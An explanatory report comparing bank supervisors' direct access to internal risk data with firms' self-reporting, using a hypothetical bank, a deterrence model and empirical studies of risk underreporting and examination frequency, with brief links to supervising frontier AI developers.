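# Supervisors' direct access to firms' internal risk data, compared with self-reporting

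## What does a regulator see in a firm's reports, and what can it see from inside?

Banks, like other firms whose failure would harm outsiders, have to tell government agencies about the risks they run. Much of this information is self-reported. The firm prepares and submits it, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. Bank regulators also have direct access, meaning that they can see internal risk data that the bank has not selected or summarised for them. Internal risk data are whatever a firm uses to track its own risks. At a bank, they include loan files, records of trading limit breaches and credit officers' lists of borrowers they worry about. At an AI developer, they include model outputs, test results, monitoring alerts and incident records.

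Most of the evidence on whether direct access finds trouble earlier than self-reporting comes from banking, where governments have used both for well over a century. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank and one of three federal bank regulators, now lists the earliest possible detection of serious threats to a bank as one of its two primary objectives in supervision, according to Starling Insights' *US Fed Issues Updated Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026).

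Risk is harder to report than most things that governments regulate. Tarullo, in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, compares banks with polluting plants. An environmental agency can measure a plant's emissions, but nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure, so the rules use substitutes such as the amount of capital a bank holds against its loans. An outsider can see from a bank's balance sheet how much it has lent against commercial property, but not how carefully it chose the borrowers or what the buildings are worth now.

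Reports to regulators are more detailed, but they also have gaps. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators imposed capital and liquidity charges on credit lines that banks had committed to honour. Tarullo has heard that some banks now offer more lines that are formally "uncommitted", along with an informal assurance that the money will be available. Banks do not formally report uncommitted lines, so a supervisor would have to be inside the bank to notice. Tarullo more or less admits that this is hearsay, but he also gives an older, better-supported example. The first international capital rules required no capital against credit lines of up to one year, so banks wrote a great many lines that ran for slightly less than a year. The public could not see this happening, but two supervisors at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York could, and they wrote about it.

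### One bank, seen five ways

Suppose a bank called Milldale has $10 billion of loans. Its first-quarter report puts bad loans at 2%, or $200 million, counting a loan as bad once the borrower is ninety days behind. But on 10 February its credit officers had added another $300 million of loans to their internal watch list, all on office buildings that were losing tenants, which raised the list from 2% to 5% of all loans. The buildings' owners were still paying at the time of the report, so the 2% was correct, but they stopped paying at the end of June.

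For periodic reports, the agency designs a form and the bank fills it in, mostly with totals. Milldale files a month after each quarter ends. An agency that relied on these filings would read 2% on 30 April, 2% again on 30 July and 5% on 30 October, almost nine months after the credit officers changed their minds. The great advantage of reports is that they are uniform, so an analyst can compare thousands of banks without visiting any. This is called off-site monitoring. It is usually done with statistical models, and a good model might flag Milldale before October because the bank had lent so much against offices.

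An agency makes an information request when it already suspects a problem. It picks the subject, but the bank's staff still run the search. Suppose an analyst at the agency reads in March that office rents are falling and asks Milldale for every office loan and its internal grade. The list arrives in early April and includes the $300 million of downgrades. If she had asked for overdue office loans instead, the list would have been almost empty.

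In an on-site examination, supervisors inspect files and systems and question staff, though they may do some of this remotely. Examiners who come to Milldale in June draw their own sample of loans, read the leases and appraisals, ask the loan officers about them, and find the 5%. They may also decide that the credit officers graded too leniently and that 7% is more accurate, which nobody could learn from the bank's own grades. But what examiners find depends on the date. *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) describes the traditional model as one full examination a year, which assesses the bank as of a single moment. Smaller banks still had this model when the paper was written. If the examiners had come to Milldale in January, they would have found 2%.

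The largest banks get a dedicated team, which follows one firm all year. A team with desks inside the firm is called a resident team. Milldale is too small for one, but a team there would receive the monthly credit report that goes to Milldale's board, and would see the watch list jump in early March. The report is a summary written by Milldale's staff, but a bank that falsified it would mislead its own directors, who rely on it, as well as the regulator. The team could also ask the chief risk officer about the jump that same week.

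The last method is the data pull, in which the regulator's software extracts records from the firm's database. (In a "push", the firm sends them.) A nightly pull of Milldale's loan records would pick up the new grades on 11 February, but not the reason for them. If the credit officers had discussed the tenants over lunch but left the grades unchanged, the pull would not pick up the discussion.

| Form of access | Who selects the information | How raw it is | How fresh it is | What the regulator can do with it | First sight of Milldale's 5% |
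|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic report | Agency designs the form, bank fills it in | Totals | One to four months old | Apply rules tied to reported figures, or ask questions | 30 October |
| Information request | Agency picks the subject, bank runs the search | Lists and documents | Current when the bank answers | Ask again, or send examiners | Early April |
| On-site examination | Examiners | Original files and interviews | Current that week, then ageing until the next visit | Demand corrections, change the bank's rating | June |
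| Dedicated team | The team, from what the bank produces for its own use | Management reports, with files on demand | Days to weeks old | Question managers at once, demand corrections | Early March |
| Data pull | Agency, within the fields of the database | Single records | A day old | Nothing, until an official with powers reads the result | 11 February |

The data pull finds Milldale's bad news first because the news entered a database on the first day. A pull would never find Tarullo's informal promises to customers, though a team might hear of them in a meeting.

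A regulator's ability to act also depends more on law than on the form of access. A plain report can be enough to oblige a regulator to act, since Congress requires the US agencies to take certain measures as a bank's capital falls through set categories. Officials with full access to a firm's data but no power to give orders could not make the firm change its conduct. This is why Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as the power to gather information combined with the discretion to act on it. Supervision in this sense is continuing oversight by officials who can demand non-public information and decide for themselves what to ask for and how to respond.

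### How supervisors watch a large bank

*Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies* (12 U.S.C. § 481), which goes back to 1864, provides the legal right to look inside a national bank. The Comptroller of the Currency, who heads the federal agency that charters national banks, appoints examiners with power to make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and to question its officers under oath. The section does not limit examiners to matters the bank has already reported, and the Comptroller decides how often they examine it. If an affiliate of the bank refuses to give them information, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day and can forfeit its rights as a national bank.

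Outsiders knew little about how supervisors used such powers day to day until Eisenbach and colleagues described it. They all worked at the New York Fed, the regional arm of the Federal Reserve that then oversaw twelve of the sixteen largest and most complex financial firms under Fed supervision. They had its internal staffing data up to 2014, and they say they are not judging whether the system works.

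Each of those firms had its own supervisory team of 8 to 21 people, 12 on average, plus about 9 specialists in particular kinds of risk. The head of the team dealt with the firm's chief executive and board. Financial analysts met the chief financial officer, other members followed the main lines of business, and the risk specialists met the internal auditors and the chief risk officer's staff. Team members often asked several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They also asked managers how they had become comfortable with a decision and what analysis they had done first.

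The teams could request any report or data that the firm produced. In practice they didn't have to ask for most of it, because they had access to the firm's internal reporting systems and received a very large number of internal reports, some daily. They particularly valued reports written for senior managers and directors, which showed what the decision-makers knew. But there was too much to read closely, so the teams mostly looked for changes since the last report. A team at Milldale would probably notice if the watch list jumped from 2% to 5% in a month, but might miss a gradual rise over two years.

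Eisenbach and colleagues call this routine of meetings and reading "continuous monitoring". When something looked wrong, the team could examine it more closely, either informally or through a formal examination with an announcement letter, a written scope, tests of individual transactions and a final report to the firm. Teams often preferred the informal route because it was quicker. In 2014, examinations of single firms took the equivalent of 25 full-time staff, compared with 113 for routine monitoring and miscellaneous work.

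The Federal Reserve's strategy left the bank responsible for finding and managing its risks. Supervisors checked how well the bank did this and made their own assessment of its capital and ready cash. Even in their deeper work, they mostly did not try to recalculate the bank's risks.

Supervisors also did not have to be in a firm's building to see its internal data. The New York Fed's teams had spent roughly 90% of their hours at the firms over the previous decade, but by 2014 this had fallen to about 55%. Remote access to the firms' systems had become easy, and the New York Fed wanted its staff to share information with each other and stay independent of the banks. The team sizes of 2014 may well be out of date, since Tarullo cites press reports from October 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30%.

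When a team finds a weakness, it usually sends the board a "matter requiring attention", a confidential demand that the bank fix something within a reasonable time. The New York Fed issued about 1,340 of these to its largest firms between January 2011 and November 2014. It also issued about 160 of the more urgent kind, but only about 20 formal actions such as cease-and-desist orders, most of which become public. Banks took an average of 1.4 years to resolve the ordinary demands they had closed by the end of that period. At that pace, a demand that Milldale received in March would still be open when its October report showed 5%. A bank and its supervisors can therefore lose the advantage of finding a problem early if they are slow to resolve it.

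Somebody also has to check that the bank has fixed the problem. In the period Eisenbach and colleagues describe, supervisors used both their own testing and the work of the bank's internal auditors. The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) tells examiners not to repeat the bank's own validation, except in cases such as when supervisors have found its internal audit department ineffective or unsatisfactory. So even when supervisors discover a problem through direct access, they may now rely largely on the bank's own report that it has been fixed.

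The other main product of this work is a rating. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), US agencies have scored banks on a common scale since 1979, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Examiners grade capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity, whose initials spell CAMEL, and then give an overall grade. A 1996 revision added sensitivity to market risk, making it CAMELS. Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026) describes the ratings as highly confidential and notes that every bank, savings association and credit union has one. The parent companies of large banks have a separate rating. A bank with a poor rating pays more for deposit insurance and needs approval to change its directors or senior managers. Because ratings are confidential, Milldale's depositors would not know if the June examiners lowered its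 asset quality grade from 2 to 3, though its managers would feel the effects.

In May 2026 the agencies proposed to stop giving the management grade special weight, and to reserve grades of 3 or worse mainly for weaknesses that create material financial risk. The comment period closed on 17 August. The change would probably tie ratings more closely to a bank's financial condition, which is what firms' reports cover best.

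### Supervisors, auditors and invited assessors

Like supervisors, statutory auditors are outsiders who see a firm's internal data. They are accounting firms that many companies must by law hire to give an opinion on whether the annual accounts are fair. Milldale's auditor would want to see the watch list, since it bears on how much the bank should set aside for losses. But the bank pays the auditor, and the auditor has no power to make Milldale stop lending against offices. Bank regulators keep the roles separate. The Federal Reserve's *SR 13-1 / CA 13-1* gives guidance on internal audit at banks with more than $10 billion in assets. It discusses restrictions on the services an external auditor may provide, and separately covers how far examiners may rely on the internal auditors.

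An invited assessor needs the company's consent. Milldale could bring in consultants to review its office loans and show them every file, more than any examiner would have time to read. But it would also settle with them in advance what they could look at and who would see the findings, and it could decline to have them back. A supervisor does not need the bank's consent, and the findings belong to the agency. A company can therefore let an invited assessor see a great deal while still controlling how independent that assessor is.

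The distinction matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because most of what governments officially know about their risks is self-reported. Some of those risks arise from internal deployment, a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including models it has not released. Wills argues that supervisors could find out about such uses and about new capabilities that a developer has not made public. Embedded assessment, which began in 2026, gives outside assessors access similar to an employee's to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, but at the developer's invitation.

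## Why might a firm's reports leave out risks that the firm knows about?

Milldale's April report left out $300 million of loans that the bank's own credit officers distrusted. The bank broke no rule, because the form covered only loans ninety days behind. If the agency changed the form to include the watch list too, Milldale's managers would have to decide whether to answer truthfully. Doing so would be expensive, because a bank that reports more risk generally has to hold more capital and pay more for deposit insurance.

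Let g be what Milldale would save by understating the risk. The agency checks the answer with probability q, and if it checks, it finds the missing loans and makes Milldale pay F. (F covers everything a caught bank pays, including the costs it had dodged.) Honesty costs Milldale g for certain, while hiding costs it qF on average. A bank that cared only about money would therefore tell the truth when

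qF ≥ g

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, derive the same condition, in different notation, for anyone who has done something harmful and can either report it or stay silent. They assume that people report truthfully when the two sides of the condition are equal.

If an honest answer would cost Milldale $3 million and the agency checks one answer in ten, the penalty for a dishonest answer must be at least $30 million to deter it. If the agency checked half the answers, $6 million would be enough.

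This assumes that Milldale pays at once. If the penalty comes two years later, and Milldale discounts future costs at 15% a year because money is tight, $30 million weighs on its managers like $23 million today. The bank may also fail before anyone collects. If it survives with probability v, discounts at rate d and pays after t years, the condition becomes

qvF / (1 + d)^t ≥ g

| Milldale's situation, with a 10% chance of a check | Average cost of hiding if the penalty is $30 million | Smallest penalty that makes honesty pay |
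|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | $3.0 million | $30 million |
| Pays two years later | $2.3 million | $40 million |
| Pays two years later, with a 30% chance of failing first | $1.6 million | $57 million |

F can't usefully exceed what a firm is able to pay. Kaplow and Shavell's model includes a maximum sanction, which they suggest interpreting as a person's wealth. If earlier losses had left Milldale with only $40 million of its own money, threatening it with a $57 million penalty would add nothing. The agency would instead have to raise q from 10% to just over 14%, or find out sooner. Direct access could in principle do both. It would matter most at the weakest banks, which find new capital most expensive and are also most likely to fail before they pay.

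### The case for self-reporting

Governments have good reasons to rely on self-reports anyway. A firm knows its own business better than any examiner will, and collecting a form costs much less than sending a team of examiners. Kaplow and Shavell show that self-reporting can also make enforcement cheaper without encouraging anyone to misbehave.

In a hypothetical group of a thousand banks, 200 have taken a forbidden risk. The agency examines one bank in ten, at $1 million each, and fines each offender it finds $30 million. The 100 examinations cost $100 million, and a bank that takes the risk can expect to pay $3 million on average. The agency then offers a flat charge of $3 million to any bank that reports itself, and the 200 accept. It now examines one in ten of the other 800 banks, for $80 million. Taking the risk still costs a bank $3 million, so no more banks take it than before.

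Banks that report their own violations also avoid the uncertainty of whether they will be caught, which benefits any that dislike risk. Kaplow and Shavell mention in a footnote that early notice can limit the damage, as with a toxic spill. For a bank regulator, that might be the biggest benefit. The case for self-reporting is stronger when examiners miss some offenders, because the agency then has to examine more banks to maintain the deterrent, so each self-report saves it more work.

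But the agency has to keep looking, because the 200 owned up only because of the one-in-ten chance of being examined. In Kaplow and Shavell's analysis, when offences differ in gravity, the best policy is to examine people who report no wrongdoing most often and never to examine those who confess to the worst offences. An agency that sent its examiners wherever the reports looked bad would do roughly the opposite, though it might have other good reasons for going there.

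The argument also depends on conditions that often don't hold. The discount for self-reporting must be large enough given the odds of detection, and Kaplow and Shavell think it is often too small in practice. Firms must know what they have done and estimate those odds fairly accurately. The agency must also be able to handle the reports cheaply. In the example, the scheme would lose money if collecting each payment cost the agency more than about $111,000.

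The saving from self-reporting also depends on how the agency finds offenders, and it arises when officials examine firms one at a time. Kaplow and Shavell see little or no saving where officers watch everyone at once, as police do at the roadside, because the police must keep watching even if one driver confesses. A nightly data pull, and perhaps a resident team, seems more like roadside policing than an examination. An agency that already had these would probably save little by getting banks to confess.

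Milldale's doubtful loans are still on its books, so the agency could reduce the cost of reporting them honestly only by letting the bank hold less capital against loans it had just admitted were risky, which would defeat the purpose of asking. The agency can therefore adjust only q and F. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) add in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that models like Kaplow and Shavell's don't account for changes in the price of capital. A bank that understates its risk in a crisis saves capital when it is most expensive, and may be able to pay the penalty after the market has recovered.

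### How much do banks understate?

Nobody can measure a bank's risk of failure, as Tarullo pointed out, so researchers can't simply compare a bank's report with its true risk. They have had to study parts of banking where the truth becomes known later, or where two banks have to estimate the same thing.

Trading desks are the clearest example. Large banks report a figure called value-at-risk, usually the loss that a desk should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A bank that doubles its bets should double its value-at-risk, so exceptions should be equally rare at cautious and reckless banks. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an honest bank with a good model would average 0.63 exceptions per quarter.

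Begley and colleagues collected these figures by hand for 16 commercial banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013, giving them 497 quarterly observations. Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter, close to what it should be, but the average was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 in 2007–2009. Some of that rise must be because markets became more volatile than anyone's model had allowed for. To account for this, they compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. They estimate, under several simplifying assumptions, that such a bank was understating its trading risk by about 20%. One standard deviation is a big fall for a single bank, though, because it includes the differences between banks, whose equity ranged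 from 4.15% of assets at the 25th percentile to 8.94% at the 75th.

Begley and colleagues used the way penalties increase with exceptions to test whether weak banks just had worse models. To set a bank's capital, regulators multiply its value-at-risk by three if it has had up to four exceptions in the past year. The multiplier rises with further exceptions, reaching four at ten exceptions. From the fifth exception, the bank also has to prove that its model is sound. A bank with four to eight exceptions in three quarters could expect to face this scrutiny anyway, so it had less to lose by understating its risk again. Such banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer than four exceptions in the three quarters.

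The higher group had only 24 observations, probably mostly from the crisis, when exceptions were common. Controlling for the bank, the quarter and the bank's equity reduces the gap to a little over one exception. This is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the main result. Sizova, who collected a larger sample by hand, also reports evidence of understatement.

Risk estimates for loans are harder to test, because a bad loan can take years to go wrong. But big loans often come from a syndicate of banks, and each bank has to estimate the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used confidential data on 14,870 of these loans from 2010 to 2013, with estimates from 15 banks. They measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median of the banks reporting on that loan.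 One bank's estimates were 25% below the median on average, and another's were 69% above it.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower default probabilities. For each percentage point by which a bank's main capital ratio was lower, its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower, when the median estimate was 0.7%. The link was stronger for loans that were large, risky or made to private companies, which outsiders know less about. Plosser and Santos consider several explanations other than deliberate underreporting. A bank with a taste for risk might hold little capital and also judge borrowers to be safer, but the link persists within the same bank over time. Incompetence should produce estimates that are too high as well as too low. At the low-capital banks, the reported probabilities also explained less of the variation in the loans' interest rates, so the people setting those rates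 were apparently using information left out of the reported estimates.

This shows that weaker banks were more optimistic than others, not that they were wrong. Some of the banks were also still on a trial run, in which the estimates did not yet set their capital. The published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), still concludes that banks with less capital report lower risk.

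Other work on syndicated loans suggests that honest banks can easily disagree about a borrower's risk. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks differed a lot in their default estimates, but only a few were systematically high or low. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links such differences to the banks' credit models and private information as well as their incentives.

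*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares banks' estimates of default risk with whether borrowers later defaulted. From 2007, Germany let banks use their own models to set the capital they held against loans. Forty-five banks, mostly large ones, did so. They switched one loan portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose reported default probability determined its capital and others whose reported probability had no effect on it.

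For the same firm in the same year, these banks reported a probability of default 22 to 29% lower on loans they had moved to their models than on loans they had not. The estimates should have been about the same, because the borrower was the same, but only the probabilities for the moved loans determined how much capital a bank needed. The lower estimates reduced the capital requirement by roughly 12 to 18%.

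The borrowers did not turn out to be safer. For loans under the banks' models, the average reported probability of default was 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year from 2008 to 2012. For loans still under the old rules, the banks reported 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised required capital for the loans under the models by €34.7 billion, or 76%, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope figure. The period began with a recession that lasted until early 2009, but the recession hit both sets of loans, and the gap between them lasted through the recovery.

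The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%, so someone at these banks seems to have known that those loans were riskier than reported. Banks did not report interest rates to the central bank, so Behn and colleagues had to work them out from repayments and the borrowers' accounts, which they could do for only a fraction of the loans. An examiner with access to the loan contracts could have read the rates directly.

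### What could direct access cure?

A report can leave out a risk because somebody lied, because the rules allowed an answer that made the firm look better than it was, or because nobody at the firm had connected the facts that showed the risk. The report would look much the same to an analyst in all three cases.

The condition qF ≥ g applies to lying, and direct access is well suited to detecting it. If Milldale left the $300 million off the new form, an agency that pulled its loan grades every night would see the discrepancy almost immediately. With a 90% chance of prompt detection, a penalty of about $3.3 million would be enough to deter the lie. Examiners who visited once a year could also compare the form with the watch list, but they would do so later. These checks work only if the credit officers keep recording what they think, and they may record less if they know the agency is reading.

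However, none of the three studies found a banker reporting a number he knew to be false, and Behn and colleagues say their paper is not about fraud. When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank did not usually lower its reported probability of default. The underestimation was worst in new loans. Loans made in the year after the reform defaulted more often than predicted, and in 2009 the gap was about 0.8 percentage points larger than for loans made the year before. The most likely explanation is that banks stopped including bad news in their estimates once it raised their capital requirements. For example, a loan officer may charge a higher rate because he dislikes a borrower's management, while the model uses only the borrower's accounts, and neither step is dishonest.

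Similarly, Begley and colleagues found that when banks had little equity, the value-at-risk they reported for trading responded less to recent market swings. This suggests that the banks chose convenient ways to estimate volatility. Before their large losses, JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both changed risk models in ways that lowered their measured risk.

Direct access helps less with this kind of gap, because the supervisor may already have seen the choice and allowed it. German supervisors had approved every model in Behn and colleagues' study, and banks had to show that they had used each one internally for at least three years. Many banks had more than a hundred models, with thousands of parameters. Raw loan files would still have been useful, because a supervisor could have asked why the loans with low default probabilities had high interest rates. But the supervisor would also have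 to be willing to overrule the bank. In *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, Mosk, Ongena and colleagues studied a 2011 European exercise that pushed banks to raise their capital ratios. Banks substantially raised their reported capital by changing regulatory adjustments, without a matching rise in book equity or fall in risk. The amount varied so much between countries that Mosk and colleagues suspect national authorities of being lenient with their own banks.

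A firm may also have the information that reveals a risk without recognising the risk. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a company that doesn't realise that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxin. At Milldale, the commercial lending office and a subsidiary might each have lent $150 million to companies owned by the same landlord, and recorded him under different names in separate databases. Each office knows about its own loans, but nobody knows that the bank has lent $300 million to one man's companies. A bigger penalty might persuade the bank to spend money on better records, but it would not otherwise make the report accurate, because nobody has decided to hide anything. Reading one office's files would not help examiners much either. An agency that pulled both databases and matched the names itself could find the combined loans, which Milldale's own managers don't know about.

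## Do examiners detect failing banks earlier than models built on banks' reports?

Examiners can find risks that a bank's reports leave out, but they visit only occasionally, while reports arrive every quarter. To see which gives the earlier warning, researchers pick a date before a set of bank failures and rank all the banks from riskiest to safest, once by examiners' latest CAMEL ratings and once by a statistical model that uses only the quarterly reports. The better method puts more of the banks that later failed near the top.

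Suppose an agency supervises 1,000 banks, 25 of which will fail within two years, and has enough staff to look closely at 100. If 22 of the 25 are among the 100 it picks, it has missed three failures and raised 78 false alarms. With a list of 200, it might catch 24 failures, but it would raise 176 false alarms. Missed failures are expensive. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) puts the average loss to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks, at 23 cents per dollar of a failed bank's assets. False alarms waste examiners' time and disrupt healthy banks. Any method can catch more failures by flagging more banks, so examiners and models should be compared using lists of the same length.

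### How quickly a rating goes stale

Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, ran this test on the US bank failures of the late 1980s, when many banks went several years without an examination. Their model took seven figures from each bank's report, all as percentages of its assets. These were equity, net income, securities, large certificates of deposit, foreclosed property, loans at least ninety days overdue, and loans on which the bank had stopped counting interest as income. A formula called a probit turned them into a probability of failure:

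p = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇)

The x's are the seven figures, the b's are weights, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. Cole and Gunther estimated the weights from the reports for the end of 1985 and the failures between April 1986 and March 1988. They then applied these weights to the figures for the end of 1987 to predict failures from April 1988 to March 1990, as a regulator could have done at the time.

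The ratings covered 9,880 banks, of which 244 failed in those two years. Since there are only five overall ratings, the average of the five component grades determined the order of banks with the same rating. Each method then flagged the 10% of banks it ranked worst.

| Date of the figures behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
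| Last two quarters of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Last three quarters of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Fresh ratings were barely better than the model, with a gap of 2 percentage points, or five banks at most. When Cole and Gunther added ratings that were three quarters old, the ratings did worse than the model. The first five rows understate how quickly ratings lose accuracy, because each row includes the fresher ratings from the rows above. Over the whole sample, the ratings missed about 63 failures and the model missed about 29. But nearly four in five of the banks the model flagged survived.

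Either result could have occurred at Milldale. A June examination would have revealed the downgrades about four months before the report of 30 October. But if the latest rating dated from January, before the downgrades, it would have been much less useful by then than the new report. A resident team or a data pull might keep supervisors' information from becoming so outdated, but the ratings in this test came from periodic visits.

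The test is a little unfair to examiners. Their ratings describe a bank's condition, and a bank that recovers because the examiners found a problem in time counts as a false alarm. The FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement*, part of its history of the banking crises of the 1980s and early 1990s, reports that 4,808 banks had one of the two worst ratings at some point between 1980 and 1994, and only 27% of them failed. The rest survived or merged with another bank without the FDIC's financial help. Some of those must have been successes for the examiners, but it is hard to know how many.

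Still, Cole and Gunther found similar results for other two-year periods between 1988 and 1992. They concluded that regulators should use models to complement examinations.

### What an old examination can still add

An examiner's rating can predict failure less well than a fresh report and still contain information that the report lacks. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, looked for such information in about 49,000 full examinations from 1989 to 1995. They used two models to forecast each bank's next rating. One used the bank's latest report and some background facts, such as its region, and the other added the bank's previous rating. If the second model forecast better, the previous examination must have produced information that was still useful and not in the report.

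To score a model, Hirtle and Lopez took the probability pₙ that it had given to the rating each bank actually received, and averaged over all N banks:

score = −(1/N) Σ log pₙ

Lower scores are better. A model that gave a bank's correct rating a 50% chance scores 0.69 for that bank, and one that gave it an 80% chance scores 0.22.

In the early part of the period, when many banks were in trouble, adding a bank's previous rating to the model improved forecasts of its new rating until the previous one was six or seven quarters old. Later in the period, it helped until it was ten to twelve quarters old. For banks already rated 3 or worse, it helped for only three to six quarters, presumably because conditions change faster at weak banks. In 1990, when the previous rating was no more than six quarters old, the model got 67% of new ratings right without it and 75% with it. When the previous rating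 was older, both versions were right about 40% of the time. Ratings more than three years old usually made the forecasts worse.

Hirtle and Lopez treat six to twelve quarters as an upper limit on the time between examinations, because by then the old findings are no longer useful. That limit may be too long, because their models forecast the examiners' next rating rather than failure, and examiners know the bank's previous rating. If examiners are reluctant to change it, old ratings will look more informative than they are.

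These results are compatible with Cole and Gunther's. Suppose Milldale and a neighbouring bank file identical reports in September, both showing a rise in overdue loans. Eighteen months earlier, examiners had criticised Milldale's credit officers and praised the neighbour's. An analyst who could use only the reports or the old ratings should use the reports, since the examiners could not have known about the new overdue loans. But if she has both, she should worry more about Milldale.

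Investors might also notice trouble before supervisors do. Hirtle and Lopez describe a 1998 paper in which Berger, Davies and Flannery compared supervisors' ratings of banks' parent companies with market information, such as downgrades by bond-rating agencies. Each helped to forecast the other, so neither supervisors nor markets always learned first. But the supervisors' findings were useful only when the examination was very recent. In an earlier paper, Berger and Davies found that a bank's shares tended to do badly after examiners lowered its rating, even though the rating was secret. Examiners had apparently found bad news that investors didn't yet have. Cole and Gunther note that some of this news reached investors through the bank's own reports.

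### Fewer examinations in the 1980s

Until the early 1970s, US regulators examined every bank about once a year. After a large national bank failed in 1973, the Comptroller of the Currency commissioned a review from the accounting firm Haskins & Sells, which recommended more computer analysis of banks' reports and fewer detailed audits of their assets. The Comptroller's office introduced its first computerised monitoring system in 1975. According to the FDIC's *Off-Site Surveillance Systems*, the agency's examinations fell from 5,426 in 1976 to 2,886 in 1977. By 1985 the FDIC allowed up to five years between examinations of a small bank with a good rating.

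Examinations became less frequent partly because of the new systems and partly because there were fewer examiners. The Carter and Reagan administrations both wanted a smaller government, and hiring freezes helped reduce the number of federal and state examiners from 7,165 in 1979 to 6,132 in 1984. Over roughly the same years, the number of banks with a rating of 4 or 5 rose from 217 to 1,140. The agencies meant to concentrate their remaining examiners on weak banks, but the time between examinations grew even for those banks.

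| Average days between examinations | 1979 | 1986 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks rated 1 | 392 | 845 | 380 |
| Banks rated 2 | 396 | 656 | 357 |
| Banks rated 3 | 338 | 407 | 296 |
| Banks rated 4 | 285 | 363 | 279 |
| Banks rated 5 | 257 | 313 | 245 |
| All banks | 379 | 609 | 354 |

*Despite Recent Improvements, Bank Supervision Could Be More Effective And Less Burdensome* (1982), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the computer systems gave examiners better information but called their value as an early warning questionable. It recommended that the agencies compare the systems' costs and benefits, but the Federal Reserve and the FDIC declined.

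More than 1,600 banks failed between 1980 and 1994. Two years before failure, 36% of them still had a rating of 1 or 2. Among banks whose rating was less than a year old, the figure was 26%, so out-of-date examinations explain part of the problem but not most of it. The FDIC then excluded old ratings, frauds and some other special cases, which left 260 banks that still had a 1 or 2 from a fairly recent examination two years before they failed. Examiners detected most of these banks later, but 57 were still undetected a year before failure and nine six months before.

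These undetected banks made up about 28% of failures in 1980–1986 and 12% in 1987–1994. The FDIC attributes part of the decline to more frequent examinations. Examiners may also have become more suspicious after seeing so many banks fail.

The FDIC calls the decisions that reduced the number of examiners "a public policy failure", but concedes that nobody can prove more examinations would have caught the problems earlier. Examinations fell most in the Southwest, especially Texas, where the number halved between 1983 and 1985. Texas also had the most bank failures, but its economy was changing rapidly, which would have hurt banks however often examiners visited. Congress nevertheless required examinations every year from 1991, or every eighteen months for small banks with good ratings.

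Neither method was much good at predicting failures further ahead. The FDIC compared banks that failed in 1986 or 1987 with banks that survived. In 1982, the banks that later failed had equity of 8.29% of assets, compared with 8.84% at the survivors, so most of the future failures would have looked healthy. But they had lent out 59.8% of their assets, compared with 49.6% at the survivors. Banks' reports therefore gave some hint of trouble four or five years in advance, though many banks with a lot of loans never failed. Examiners generally gave such risks little weight in CAMEL ratings while a bank was performing well.

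### Reports that examiners have corrected

Models built on banks' reports may succeed partly because examiners correct those reports. A bank that expects to lose money on its loans should add to a reserve, and the addition counts as an expense. If it adds too little, it reports more profit and more capital than it has. Checking this reserve is one of an examiner's main jobs, and a bank whose reserve is too small normally has to increase it.

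If examiners made Milldale set aside another $50 million in June, its second-quarter report would show lower income and less equity. A model might then flag the bank on 30 July, and Cole and Gunther's test would count this as a success for the model. They suggest this problem as a reason why fresh ratings did so little better.

Gunther and Moore (2002), in *Loss Underreporting and the Auditing Role of Bank Exams*, tested whether examiners correct banks' reports. For 25,514 year-end reports from 1996 to 1998, they compared the figures banks first filed with the figures on record in May 2000. Poorly performing banks were more likely to have understated their losses at first. Examinations often led to revisions that made a bank look worse, even at banks with good ratings where problems were only beginning. *Financial statements and reality*, a related article by the same economists, concludes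 that banks with new difficulties often understate them significantly, "intentionally or not".

The revisions probably reflect only some of the examiners' influence. Many banks put the loss in their next report without revising the old one, as Milldale did in the example. The late 1990s were also a calm period for banks, and Gunther and Moore expect more understatement in a downturn, when examiners have less time for routine visits.

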